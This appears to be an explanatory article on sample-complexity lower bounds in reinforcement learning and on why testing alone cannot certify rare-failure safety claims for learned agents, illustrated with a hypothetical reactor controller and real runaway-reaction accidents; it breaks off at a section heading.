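# Sample-complexity limits on verifying the safety of learned agents by testing alone

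## Agents, trials and kinds of safety claim

A learned agent is a computer program that acquired its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Examples include game-playing systems, robot controllers and assistants that edit code for a user. Because nobody wrote the agent's rules, developers cannot simply read them to find out what it will do, so they mostly judge it by running it many times and watching what happens. Learning theory contains theorems about how much experience a learner needs before its behaviour comes close to the best possible. Researchers call this amount the sample complexity of the learning problem, and in some settings it is more than anyone could gather by running trials.

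The same kind of mathematics applies to safety. When a learned agent has passed many trials without doing harm, its developer may want to claim that it does little harm on average, that a particular disaster is rarer than some stated rate, or that the disaster never happens. The same trials can be ample evidence for one of these claims and nearly useless for another.

### A controller for a chemical plant

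In a hypothetical chemical plant, a learned controller runs the reactor. Over an eight-hour shift it makes 100 decisions about heating, cooling, feed and venting. Each decision, together with the plant's response, is one interaction. Each shift is one trial, so 1,000 trials contain 100,000 interactions. Each decision produces between 0 and 1 unit of output, so a flawless shift produces 100 units. Ordinary errors, such as heating too slowly, only reduce output. But if the controller keeps heating when the cooling has weakened, the reaction's own heat speeds it up until the reactor explodes. The cooling rarely weakens, so most shifts never give the controller a chance to make this error.

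Similar accidents have happened, though so far with human operators and conventional control software in charge. On 19 December 2007 a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, exploded during the company's 175th batch of a petrol additive, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traces the explosion to a loss of cooling. There had been trouble in earlier batches. Batch 1 gave off unexpected heat, and Batch 5 ran out of control in its first step. The company increased the batch size by a third from Batch 42 on, so only 133 of the 174 earlier batches were even similar in size to the last one. In the laboratory, one of the owners had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported no extreme heating, but he never went above 380°F (193°C). When investigators later heated the mixture in sealed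 cells, a second and far more violent reaction began above 390°F (199°C).

A more recent case involved a product the plant made routinely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes a reactor in Louisville, Kentucky, that exploded in November 2024 while making caramel colouring. An automatically controlled vent valve failed in the closed position. The staff did not know that the sugar in the recipe could then decompose fast enough to burst the vessel, and two of them died. Good batches made with a working valve provide little information about what happens when the valve sticks shut.

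### How learning theory describes an agent

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a very general description of how an agent interacts with its environment. Reinforcement learning is the study of learning by trial and error from rewards. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The observation and reward may be partly random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from that history. In the plant, the observation is a set of sensor readings and the reward is the output earned.

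The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy's value is its expected return, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) because no reward exceeds 1. This bound, called the effective horizon, also indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, about one shift, and a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) instead divides time into episodes of H steps and adds up the rewards without discounting. This version fits the plant more naturally, with H equal to 100 and a policy's value equal to its expected output per shift.

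Most of the theorems require more structure than a history alone. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the environment is always in one of S states, the agent chooses among A actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) deals mostly with MDPs that have finitely many states and actions. In such an MDP, at least one policy is best from every starting state, so "the best possible" has a definite meaning.

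S grows quickly with the number of quantities in the description. Six quantities with ten distinguishable levels each give the reactor a million states. Whether the Markov condition holds also depends on what the description includes. Mineral scale inside the cooling system, one of the faults that investigators thought credible at T2, changes how well the reactor sheds heat. If no sensor measures the scale, the reactor can behave differently after identical readings, and only the history-based model fits. Engineers who do not know how much scale there is must allow for every possible amount. The environment class is the set of environments that a learner or tester cannot rule out in advance.

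### Near-optimal behaviour and two meanings of sample complexity

*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) notes that no algorithm can identify the best policy with complete confidence from finite experience. Theorists therefore settle for a policy that is ε-optimal, or near-optimal, meaning that its value V^π falls short of the best possible value V* by at most ε. They also accept a probability of at most δ that the method misses this target because the experience was unrepresentative. The confidence is 1 − δ. For the plant, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 would mean that at least 95% of repetitions of the entire learning process yield a controller within one unit per shift of the best one. The 95% applies to the learning procedure and is not the probability that the particular controller now running the plant is near-optimal.

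Sample complexity has two meanings. In 2003, Kakade introduced the one that counts an agent's mistakes. As the agent interacts with its environment indefinitely, a mistake is any step at which its current policy is not ε-optimal from its current state. A sample-complexity bound is a number that the count of mistakes exceeds with probability at most δ, for any starting state and any MDP of the given size. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the bound as ζ(ε, δ, S, A, γ, R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. An algorithm is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in MDPs", if its bound grows no faster than a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, log(1/δ), R_max and the effective horizon. Lattimore and colleagues apply the same count to arbitrary environment classes.

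A bound on the number of mistakes does not limit when they occur. A bound of 10,000, for example, allows 9,000 mistakes in the first month and the other 1,000 scattered over ten years. The definition also does not require the agent to detect when it has made its last mistake.

In its other meaning, sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner runs before it stops. This meaning applies to what Darwiche Domingues and colleagues call best-policy identification, in which the learner explores, stops and outputs a single policy that must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Mistakes made while exploring don't count, so a learner could blow up the reactor 300 times without affecting this measure. That is reasonable for a simulated reactor but absurd for a real one. Theorists have proved lower bounds for both meanings of sample complexity, some of them very large, which show that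 no method can succeed with fewer samples on every environment in the class.

Neither count measures safety, and a near-optimal controller can still be dangerous. Suppose a controller matches the best one except that it explodes and destroys the plant in one shift out of 1,000, or about once a year at three shifts a day. An explosion forfeits at most the 100 units of output that the shift could have earned, so the controller's average loss is at most 0.1 unit a shift. This is well within ε = 1, so the controller counts as near-optimal.

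If an explosion carries a penalty that roughly reflects its harm, say a million units, the same controller loses about 1,000 units a shift on average and no longer qualifies. But the theorems assume rewards on a fixed scale, and on a scale that runs to a million units, an accuracy of one unit is one part in a million. The learner therefore has to reach a much smaller ε, which takes more samples.

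### What testing alone includes

Testing alone means judging a system only by its behaviour in finitely many trials, without looking inside it or relying on how it was built. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes black-box evaluation from white-box probing, which examines a model's internals, and derives separate results for each. Its black-box evaluation includes adaptive testing, in which the evaluator chooses later queries based on earlier answers, so adaptive trials still count as testing alone. The investigators who heated T2's recipe in sealed cells went beyond testing alone, because they studied the mechanism of the failure as well as how the plant's batches had turned out.

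Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) define such trials formally in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The tester draws inputs independently from the distribution the system will meet in use, runs the system on each, and applies a function that returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 otherwise. An output can be an agent's entire trajectory, so a whole shift counts as one output.

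That description assumes that the policy under test is the one that goes into use, so the controller cannot keep learning afterwards. It also assumes that trials are independent, which requires each shift to start afresh. This is not always true in real plants. A T2 owner told investigators that contamination from one batch had spoiled others. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, which is easy with explosions and much harder with subtly flawed computer code. Certifying a safety claim means supporting it at a stated confidence under stated assumptions like these.

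### Three claims about safety

An average-harm claim limits the expected harm per trial. For the plant, the claim might be that the controller loses on average fewer than two units of output a shift over the shifts it will meet in use. This kind of claim suits frequent, small errors. The tester averages the losses over n trials, and the result stabilizes after fairly few trials because no single shift can move it far. The average can mislead when the possible harms include an explosion that counts as a million units. A tester who runs 500 shifts with the controller that explodes once in 1,000 will more often than not see no explosion, and will report an average that leaves out nearly all of the expected harm.

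A failure-probability claim covers only one kind of failure. It states that p, the chance that one trial under the conditions of use ends in that failure, is below a given rate. For example, it might state that fewer than one shift in 100,000 ends in an explosion. At three shifts a day, this allows about one explosion in 91 years at a single plant, or roughly one a year across a hundred plants. If the risk is spread evenly over a shift's 100 decisions, the chance that each decision causes an explosion must stay below about one in ten million.

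Any certificate for such a claim contains two easily confused probabilities, the failure rate and the confidence with which the trials support it. Statistics cannot determine how low the failure rate should be. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then check whether the system complies, without access to its internals. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per operating hour. Over an eight-hour shift, that limit comes to about eight in a billion, which is more than a thousand times stricter than the rate in the plant example.

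Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next trial shows a kind of failure the tester has not seen before, a quantity closely related to p. Developers can fix or plan for the failures they have already seen, so they should decide when to stop testing based on the probability of a new kind. If the possible outputs are countable, this probability never rises as testing continues, and it tends to zero. But after any finite number of trials, the tester has only an upper bound on it, and that bound is above zero.

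A limit on average harm also limits the probability of failure. If an explosion has probability p per shift and always causes at least C units of harm, average harm per shift is at least p × C, so an average below L implies that p is below L/C. If C is a million and L is two, for example, a true average below two units means that p is below one in 500,000. This does not reduce the testing needed, because the tester cannot learn the true average from a set of trials without explosions.

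A no-failure claim covers every input in a stated set. For the plant, the claim is that from every starting condition within the operating limits, the controller gets through the shift without an explosion. One exception among a trillion starting conditions makes the claim false, even if the plant never starts in that condition in practice.

Testing alone can sometimes establish a claim of this kind. If the plant had only 1,000 possible starting conditions, and the plant and controller always behaved the same way from the same condition, 1,000 clean trials, one from each condition, would prove it. Real plants have far more conditions, since twenty sensors with 100 distinguishable readings each allow 10⁴⁰ combinations. Where chance plays a part, one clean run from a given condition also does not rule out an explosion on the next.

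Tests with a time limit can also miss failures that happen after the limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that counts down from a number d and first performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. For any step at which the tester stops, some value of d makes the operation happen later. Another program in the paper returns 0 within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever, so any finite set of test inputs that omits that one will reveal no fault.

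Researchers usually establish a no-failure claim by mathematical proof, which requires access to the agent that testing alone excludes. Levy and Perl cite a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which researchers formally verified against exact safety properties. The method requires the network's full architecture and weights, and Levy and Perl say the computation becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

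## How many interactions an agent needs to learn near-optimal behaviour

The simplest learning problem has no states and no consequences beyond the next reward. Suppose the plant's controller makes only one decision per shift, which of N heating programmes to run, and the shift either meets its output target or misses it. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines, and they prove many lower bounds for larger problems by embedding a bandit in them.

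### Finding the best of N similar actions

Suppose each of the N programmes meets the target with probability 1/2. A learner runs T shifts, switching between programmes in any way it likes, and then recommends one. At least one programme is run on no more than T/N of those shifts on average. Now suppose the plant changes so that this programme meets the target with probability 1/2 + ε, while the others stay the same. The learner can detect the change only on shifts when it runs that programme.

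Over m tries, the improved programme produces mε more successes than before on average, while chance moves the total by about √m/2 in either direction. The improvement is therefore hard to distinguish from chance until m reaches about 1/(4ε²). With ε = 0.05 that is 100 tries, in which an ordinary programme has about 50 successes, give or take 5, and the improved one about 55. A learner that has made far fewer tries gets nearly the same results in both plants, so it recommends the programme about equally often in both. It could still guess the right programme, but it can name only one of N, so for most programmes a correct guess is improbable.

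So if T is much smaller than N/ε², some programme gets too few tries, and the learner fails in the plant where that programme is the good one. This holds however the learner schedules its tries.

The required confidence adds a logarithm. Even after many tries, an unlucky run can make the improved programme look ordinary. The probability of such a run falls by a roughly constant factor with every further 1/ε² tries, so pushing it below δ takes a number of tries proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved the resulting bound in 2004. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, restate it as

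T ≥ c₁ × (N/ε²) × log(c₂/δ)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants and ε and δ lie below fixed limits. Confidence is much cheaper than accuracy here. Cutting the allowed chance of error from 5% to 0.05% multiplies log(1/δ) by about 2.5, while cutting ε by the same factor of 100 multiplies 1/ε² by 10,000.

Proofs for MDPs compare two environments in the same way. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) bounds the ratio between the likelihoods of the same data in two similar MDPs. With few samples, the ratio cannot fall very far, so an output that is likely in one MDP is also fairly likely in the other. If no single output is correct in both, the learner must fail too often in one of them.

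### Where the horizon factors come from

In a sequential problem, one choice can affect rewards for many steps afterwards, so the bound depends on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Lattimore and colleagues show how with an MDP that has four states, 0, 1, ⊕ and ⊖. For the plant, state 0 could be a warm-up period when the controller's actions have no effect, and state 1 the point where it picks one of N programmes. A long good run (⊕, with reward 1 per step) or a long bad run (⊖, with reward 0) follows, and eventually the cycle starts again. Every programme is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad run, except one that makes the good run slightly more likely.

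A good run lasts for about the effective horizon, so its value is on the order of 1/(1 − γ). Changing the probability of reaching a good run by about ε(1 − γ) therefore changes the expected value by about ε. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ) in the bandit bound gives about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tries for each programme, which accounts for two factors of the horizon.

The third arises because a count of mistakes includes every step at which the current policy is not ε-optimal. A controller that is still warming up, but is going to pick a poor programme, already has such a policy, even though no action available during the warm-up is wrong. The warm-up lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a single bad choice can produce that many mistakes. To make sure that these steps count, Lattimore and Hutter set the difference in probability at 16ε(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the best programme then leads to a good run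 66% of the time instead of 50%. Altogether, the number of mistakes is at least of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ)

A learner that stops and outputs an answer faces the same cubic growth for a different reason. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with two MDPs, each with two states and only one action, so the learner only has to estimate a value. In the first state, a plant runs and earns 1 per step. At each step it has a small probability of shutting down for good and earning nothing more. The two MDPs differ only in this probability. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, their formulas give 0.337% for one plant and 0.300% for the other. The running plant is then worth 75 units in the first case and just over 77 in the second, so no estimate can be within one unit of both.

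In 3,000 steps that start with the plant running, the learner sees about ten shutdowns on average in the first plant and nine in the second. A difference of one can easily arise by chance. The proof shows that with up to 3,000 such observations, any method of estimating the value has more than a one-in-ten chance of being off by more than one unit in at least one of the plants.

The shutdown probability determines how long the plant keeps running, and a small change in it changes the value by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon. Two plants can thus differ in value by 2ε when their shutdown probabilities differ by only about ε(1 − γ)². Because shutdowns are rare, their count fluctuates much less than a count of coin tosses would, so the number of samples needed to tell the plants apart grows with the third power of the horizon rather than the fourth. Lattimore and Hutter find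 the same saving in their upper bound, where Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance of the outcomes, leads to the fourth power and Bernstein's, which accounts for it, leads to the third.

### Learning by discarding models

Lattimore and colleagues have a method that comes close to the lower bound, called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). It starts from a list of N environments, one of which is the true one. They can be of any kind, including environments in which what happens next depends on the whole history. For the plant, the list might contain 50 models of the reactor with different amounts of scale in the cooling system.

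At each step, MERL considers the policies that would be optimal in each of the remaining models and finds the one for which two models' predicted returns over the next d steps differ most. The number d is several times the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, d is about 670 steps, or nearly seven shifts. If the largest difference is at most ε/4, it hardly matters which model is true, and MERL takes one step with the optimal policy of the first model on the list. If the difference is larger, MERL runs that policy for d steps and observes the return. In a real plant, one of the models might predict that this policy will blow up the reactor.

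MERL then compares the return it received with both predictions. Since the predictions differ by more than ε/4, at least one must be wrong by more than ε/8 on average. A single return is too noisy to show which, so MERL keeps a running total of each model's discrepancies and drops a model when its total exceeds what chance would plausibly produce. The true model's discrepancies average out to zero, so it stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ/4. Earlier algorithms instead compared observed transition frequencies with predicted ones, but that only works if the same situation recurs, and none does when the situation includes the whole history.

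With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes MERL makes is at most of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

which matches the lower bound except for the logarithms. The match only concerns how fast the two bounds grow. The upper bound on the number of exploration periods contains the constant 65,536, so with 50 models, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 it allows more than 30 billion periods even before the logarithm. MERL might well need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't promise that. The algorithm is also impractical to run, because the time it takes to compute optimal policies can grow exponentially with the horizon.

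For some lists the factor N is unavoidable. In the four-state example, each environment on the list favours a different programme, and trying one programme provides no information about the others. For other lists the factor is much larger than necessary. A list that covers all MDPs with S states must contain a number of models exponential in S, but a single observed transition is evidence against many of them at once. Lattimore and colleagues note that the sample complexity of finite MDPs grows at most with the square of S.

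### Lower bounds for finite Markov decision processes

In a finite MDP, the learner has to find out what each action does in each state, so the natural measure of size is the number of state-action pairs, SA. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved the first upper and lower bounds that agree in their dependence on SA, ε, δ and the horizon. A generative model is a simulator that the learner can put into any state to try any action. The lower bound on the number of sampled transitions is

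T ≥ SA/(8100 ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(SA/(72δ))

The upper bound is for a simple method that samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans as if the estimates were exact. It has the same form as the lower bound, with 68 in place of 1/8100 and log(12SA/δ) as the logarithm. Previously, the best upper bound contained the fourth power of the horizon and the best lower bound only the second, so with a horizon of 100 steps, this difference alone put them a factor of 10,000 apart.

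Both results are about estimating the optimal action values, meaning the best return still obtainable after each action in each state. The lower bound also requires ε to be below a constant and δ to be below a constant divided by SA, which is a severe condition when SA is large. Chen and colleagues prove a version that also covers learning a policy, for a failure probability of 1/4. It assumes that SA is at least 16, γ is at least 2/3 and ε is below 1/(32(1 − γ)). If the learner then draws no more than

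log(SA/4)/(4096 ε²(1 − γ)³)

samples from each pair, there is an MDP in which its policy misses the target with probability at least 1/4.

The proof applies the bandit argument across the states. In the reference MDP, the same action is best in every state. Each of the other (S − 1)(A − 1) MDPs has exactly one state where a different action is slightly better. To find that exception, the learner has to sample nearly all the state-action pairs often enough to detect the difference. The task is at least as hard for a learner in a real plant, because it cannot jump directly to any state.

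For episodes of H steps, such as the plant's shifts, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues show that for any learner that outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an MDP in which it needs on average at least

H³SA/(3456 ε²) × log(1/δ)

episodes before it stops. This is for MDPs in which the effect of an action can depend on the step as well as the state, as it might if a catalyst aged during the shift. In the MDPs they use, the learner has to leave a waiting state at the right moment, take the right path through a branching tree of states, and choose the right action at the end. There are on the order of HSA combinations, and one is slightly better than the rest. The rewards then continue for a fixed fraction of the episode, so a difference in probability of about ε/H is enough to matter, and each combination takes about H²/ε² tries.

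The theorem requires H to be at least 4, ε to be at most H/24 and δ to be at most 1/16. The tree must also be shallow compared with the length of an episode. If the effects of actions don't depend on the step, the learner no longer has to find the right moment, and the number of episodes grows as H² instead of H³. Each episode contains H interactions, so the number of interactions grows as H³ instead of H⁴. This H³ matches the cube of the effective horizon in the discounted setting. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also derive a bound for learners that never stop. If such a learner follows a deterministic policy in each episode, then in some MDP it makes mistakes in about half as many episodes as the first bound requires, with probability greater than δ.

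Chen and colleagues write that theorists have only recently settled the sample-complexity limits for MDPs with separately listed states and actions, and only for several of the major settings. They consider three sources of data: a simulator, direct interaction, and a fixed set of records. Methods that first estimate a model of the environment can reach the limits with all three. Standard forms of Q-learning, which estimates action values directly and uses less memory, do not reach them in some cases, and nobody knows whether a method of that type can always do so while keeping its memory advantage. Many problems outside these basic settings are still far from resolved, including much of what modern agents do, because a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others.

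### A plant with 10,000 states

Suppose the description of the plant contains four quantities with ten levels each, so that S = 10,000, and the controller has ten actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, on a scale of values from 0 to 100, the formula gives

SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) = 100,000/0.000001 = 10¹¹

interactions, before constants and the logarithm. At 100 interactions a shift and three shifts a day, one plant would take more than 900,000 years to produce them.

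The constants make a large difference. With these numbers, the lower bound by Chen and colleagues comes to about 2,470 samples per pair, or 247 million in all. A learner that draws no more samples than this from the simulator has at least a one-in-four chance of failing in some MDP of this size. The upper bound by Azar and colleagues, with ε just below 1 and the same chance of failure, comes to about 10¹⁴. The worst-case requirement lies between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 400,000. The figure of 10¹¹ indicates how the requirement scales and is not a proven minimum.

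Even the smaller figure of 247 million steps would take over 2,200 years on the plant itself. A simulator that runs a million steps a second would take about four minutes, and a little over a day for 10¹¹ steps. For a problem of this size, the bounds rule out learning from scratch on real equipment but not in a fast simulator, provided the simulator behaves like the plant.

The episodic bound gives a larger proven minimum: about 90 million shifts, or some 80,000 years at a single plant, for roughly the same number of states with H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. It is higher mainly because, in the episodic setting, the plant can respond differently at each of the 100 steps of a shift, so the learner has far more to find out.

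In the discounted formula, halving ε multiplies the required number of interactions by four, and adding one more quantity with ten levels multiplies it by ten. Doubling the horizon also doubles the best possible value. If ε stays at one unit, the required number of interactions grows eightfold. If the engineers always want to be within 1% of the maximum, ε doubles with the horizon and cancels two of the three factors of two, so the required number only doubles.

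### What a worst-case bound asserts

A lower bound of this kind means that, for every learner, the class contains at least one environment where too few samples make it fail with the stated probability. Different learners may fail in different environments, so the bound does not imply that a particular learner will fail in the plant its engineers have, which may be much easier than the worst case.

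A learner that falls short of near-optimal behaviour does not necessarily perform badly. In the MDPs that Chen and colleagues construct, a learner that overlooks the one exceptional action loses slightly more than 2ε, which in the example is about two units out of 77. Because the number of interactions required grows as 1/ε², a learner with a hundredth of the interactions can still aim for an ε ten times as large. The bounds also concern finding a good policy among a great many, whereas a tester usually has only one finished policy to check.

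In the worst-case environments, an action's effect in one state gives no information about its effect in any other, so a learner that has thoroughly studied the reactor at 150°C has learned nothing about 151°C. Most real equipment is different, and engineers normally assume that a reactor behaves similarly at similar temperatures. A learner that relies on this assumption faces a smaller class of environments, so the lower bound for the full class no longer applies to it. But its guarantee then holds only if the assumption is true, and at T2 the assumption failed about 10°F above the hottest laboratory batch.

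## What happens when the environment is very large

The lower bounds for finite MDPs grow in proportion to the number of states. The number of samples needed can grow much faster when the agent gets no feedback on its progress. The usual example is a combination lock, and many of the known exponential lower bounds use one.

### The combination lock

Suppose the plant has a start-up procedure of 12 steps. At each step the controller picks one of ten settings, only one of which is right, and the plant produces output only if all 12 are right. The controller isn't given the right settings, but it can restart the procedure any number of times.

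If a lamp goes out as soon as a setting is wrong, the controller can try settings for the first step until the lamp stays on, keep that setting, and move on to the second step. No step takes more than ten tries, so about 120 tries are enough. Without the lamp, a failed try shows only that one sequence out of 10¹² is wrong, and the controller needs half a trillion tries on average. At one try per shift and three shifts a day, that would take more than 450 million years.

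If the procedure had 24 steps, the plant would have about 24 states with or without the lamp, since at each step it is either on the right path or off it. The controller would need about 240 tries with the lamp, but without it there would be 10²⁴ sequences to search. The exponential growth in the search comes from hiding the state, since there are so few states.

The lock without a lamp can also be described as a fully visible environment if every sequence of settings so far counts as a separate state. The controller then always knows its state, but there are more than 10¹² of them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) makes the same comparison for a lock with K actions and H steps, which typically needs K^H states as an ordinary MDP but only a number proportional to H if states can be hidden. Under either description, the controller learns nothing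 from being partly right. If the plant's output were proportional to the number of right settings, the controller could do without the lamp by changing one setting at a time and watching whether the output rose, and it would finish within about 110 tries.

### Bounds for hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and it generally has to remember earlier observations to act well. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) credits Krishnamurthy and colleagues with proving in 2016 that finding a near-optimal policy can take a number of samples exponential in the length of the episode. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) describes the hard case as a lock with rotating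 dials and likens it to a bandit with one arm for every sequence of dial settings, so the bandit bound applies. If the right sequence of 12 settings only raises the chance of meeting the output target from 50% to 55%, N/ε² comes to 4 × 10¹⁴ tries.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, consider an agent that learns in one continuous run and can never restart. They assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as explosions. Their agent approximates a restart by acting at random for a while, because each period of random actions at least halves the remaining influence of where it began. It can then compare strategies from roughly the same starting point. The number of steps it needs does not depend on the number of hidden states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon, which here is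 the time the best strategy takes to come close to its long-run average reward. For a horizon of 12 steps, ten actions and two possible observations, the formula for the number of exploratory runs contains a factor of about 10⁶².

This is an upper bound, so it shows what suffices but not whether a better method exists. Even-Dar and colleagues write only that they feel these dependencies are the best one could hope for in general. Lattimore and colleagues later called the bounds essentially unimprovable.

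Hidden states can also add to the number of samples that a large environment already requires. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) places a lock behind a visible branching tree like the one in the episodic bound for MDPs. The learner has to find both the right branch and the right sequence, so the paper's lower bound also contains the factor HSA.

### When observations reveal enough

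Even a lamp that works at random only one time in a hundred cuts the number of tries from half a trillion to roughly 12,000. The controller repeats each candidate setting until the lamp happens to work, which takes about 100 tries on average. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) uses a lock of this kind to prove a lower bound. If the state is visible with probability α at each step, a learner that makes fewer than about 1/(3αH) tries may well see nothing useful before the final step. The number of tries needed therefore grows only in proportion to 1/α as the lamp gets worse.

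Liu and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A POMDP is weakly revealing if different mixtures of hidden states always produce measurably different distributions of observations. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, picks the model that predicts the highest return, and follows that model's best policy. If the actual return is lower than predicted, the new data are evidence against the model. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the algorithm needs a polynomial number of samples, even if there are more hidden states than possible observations.

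For the plant, the condition might hold if mineral scale in the cooling system slightly changed the temperature of the outgoing water, but it would not hold if the scale had no measurable effect until the cooling failed.

An algorithm that needs few samples can still need a lot of computation. Finding the best policy in a POMDP is intractable in general, even when all its probabilities are known, and Liu and colleagues leave an efficient version of their algorithm to future work. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a learning algorithm for a closely related condition. Its running time is quasipolynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

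Another condition limits the number of hidden states. A camera may deliver millions of different images of a plant that is always in one of a few underlying states. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* covers MDPs whose transitions have a simple structure of rank d, roughly the number of such states. The number of samples its algorithm needs is polynomial in the episode length H when d is fixed, but exponential in d. A factor of about (H/d)^d is unavoidable. For episodes of 100 steps, that factor is 2,500 if d is 2 and 10 billion if d is 10.

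*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies such a lock for learners that can also restart from a varied set of situations. The lock has only four hidden states at each step, but each can appear as many different observations. For an episode of H steps, the key is √H binary choices, so an episode of 1,600 steps has a key of 40 choices and about a trillion possible keys. From the ordinary starting point, guessing the key takes a number of samples exponential in √H. Even with the extra restarts, learning the optimal policy takes many samples.

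### Learning with good features

Learners often handle huge numbers of states by describing each state and action with d numbers, called features, and assuming that the value is a weighted sum of them, which leaves only d weights to estimate. If the features are good, one might expect the number of samples needed to depend on d and hardly at all on the number of states.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that small errors in the features can prevent an agent from learning with few samples. In their example, the agent moves through a binary tree with H levels, turning left or right at each one, and exactly one end point carries a reward. The agent can see every state and knows where each turn leads. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.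 If each end point's features point in a different one of these directions, then for any end point there are weights that predict nearly 1 there and nearly 0 at all the others. Knowing that good weights exist therefore doesn't help the agent rule out any end point, so it has to search them all.

If the predictions can be off by δ, the number of episodes needed to come within 1/2 of the best return, with probability 0.9, is at least of order

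min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

With 40 levels and δ = 0.1, about 44,000 features make the second term as large as the first, roughly 10¹². The argument holds only if the error is at least of order √(H/d). If the features predict the optimal values exactly and nothing in the environment is random, Wen and Van Roy's 2013 algorithm learns the best policy from polynomially many samples.

When rewards are random, a learner may need a very large number of queries even if its features are exact. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, assume that the optimal values are exactly linear in the features and that the learner has a simulator. In their construction, one action in each state is better than a very large number of alternatives. Its advantage is clear at the start of an episode but shrinks geometrically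 with every step. At the last step, where the rewards are random, the advantage is too small to detect. The learner therefore needs a number of queries that is exponential in either the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number.

The proof depends on the very large number of actions and on the random final rewards. The number of samples needed also becomes polynomial if the features exactly predict the values of every policy, not only the best one. This much stronger assumption would be hard for an engineer to verify for a real reactor, since nobody has run most of the policies it covers.

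### Unknown bits and shared structure

Suppose the plant has 40 valves, each of which opens either clockwise or anticlockwise, and nobody knows which. There are then 2⁴⁰ possible plants, or about 1.1 trillion. In general, b unknown bits describe a class of 2^b environments. The bound for a finite list of environments grows in proportion to the length of the list, so 40 small uncertainties seem to require an impractical number of tests.

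The number of tests the plant needs depends on how many candidates each observation can eliminate. If an engineer can turn each valve separately and watch the flow, each test halves the list of candidates, so 40 tests are enough. If the plant responds only when all 40 valves are right, each failed test eliminates just one candidate, and the engineer may have to try almost all of them. The start-up procedure with a lamp has about as many candidates, but a wrong first setting eliminates a tenth of them.

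Structure of this kind can make enormous environments manageable. Twenty quantities with ten levels each give 10²⁰ states. But if each quantity's next level depends only on its own current level, the levels of two others and which of ten actions is taken, a learner who knows which quantities affect which has only 200,000 combinations to study. Theorists call such an MDP factored, and Lattimore and colleagues cite earlier sample-complexity bounds for this case. The reduction to 200,000 depends on the assumed structure being correct. If one particular combination of all 20 levels causes an explosion, it is not among the 200,000, which each cover only three quantities and an action.

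### Infinite classes of environments

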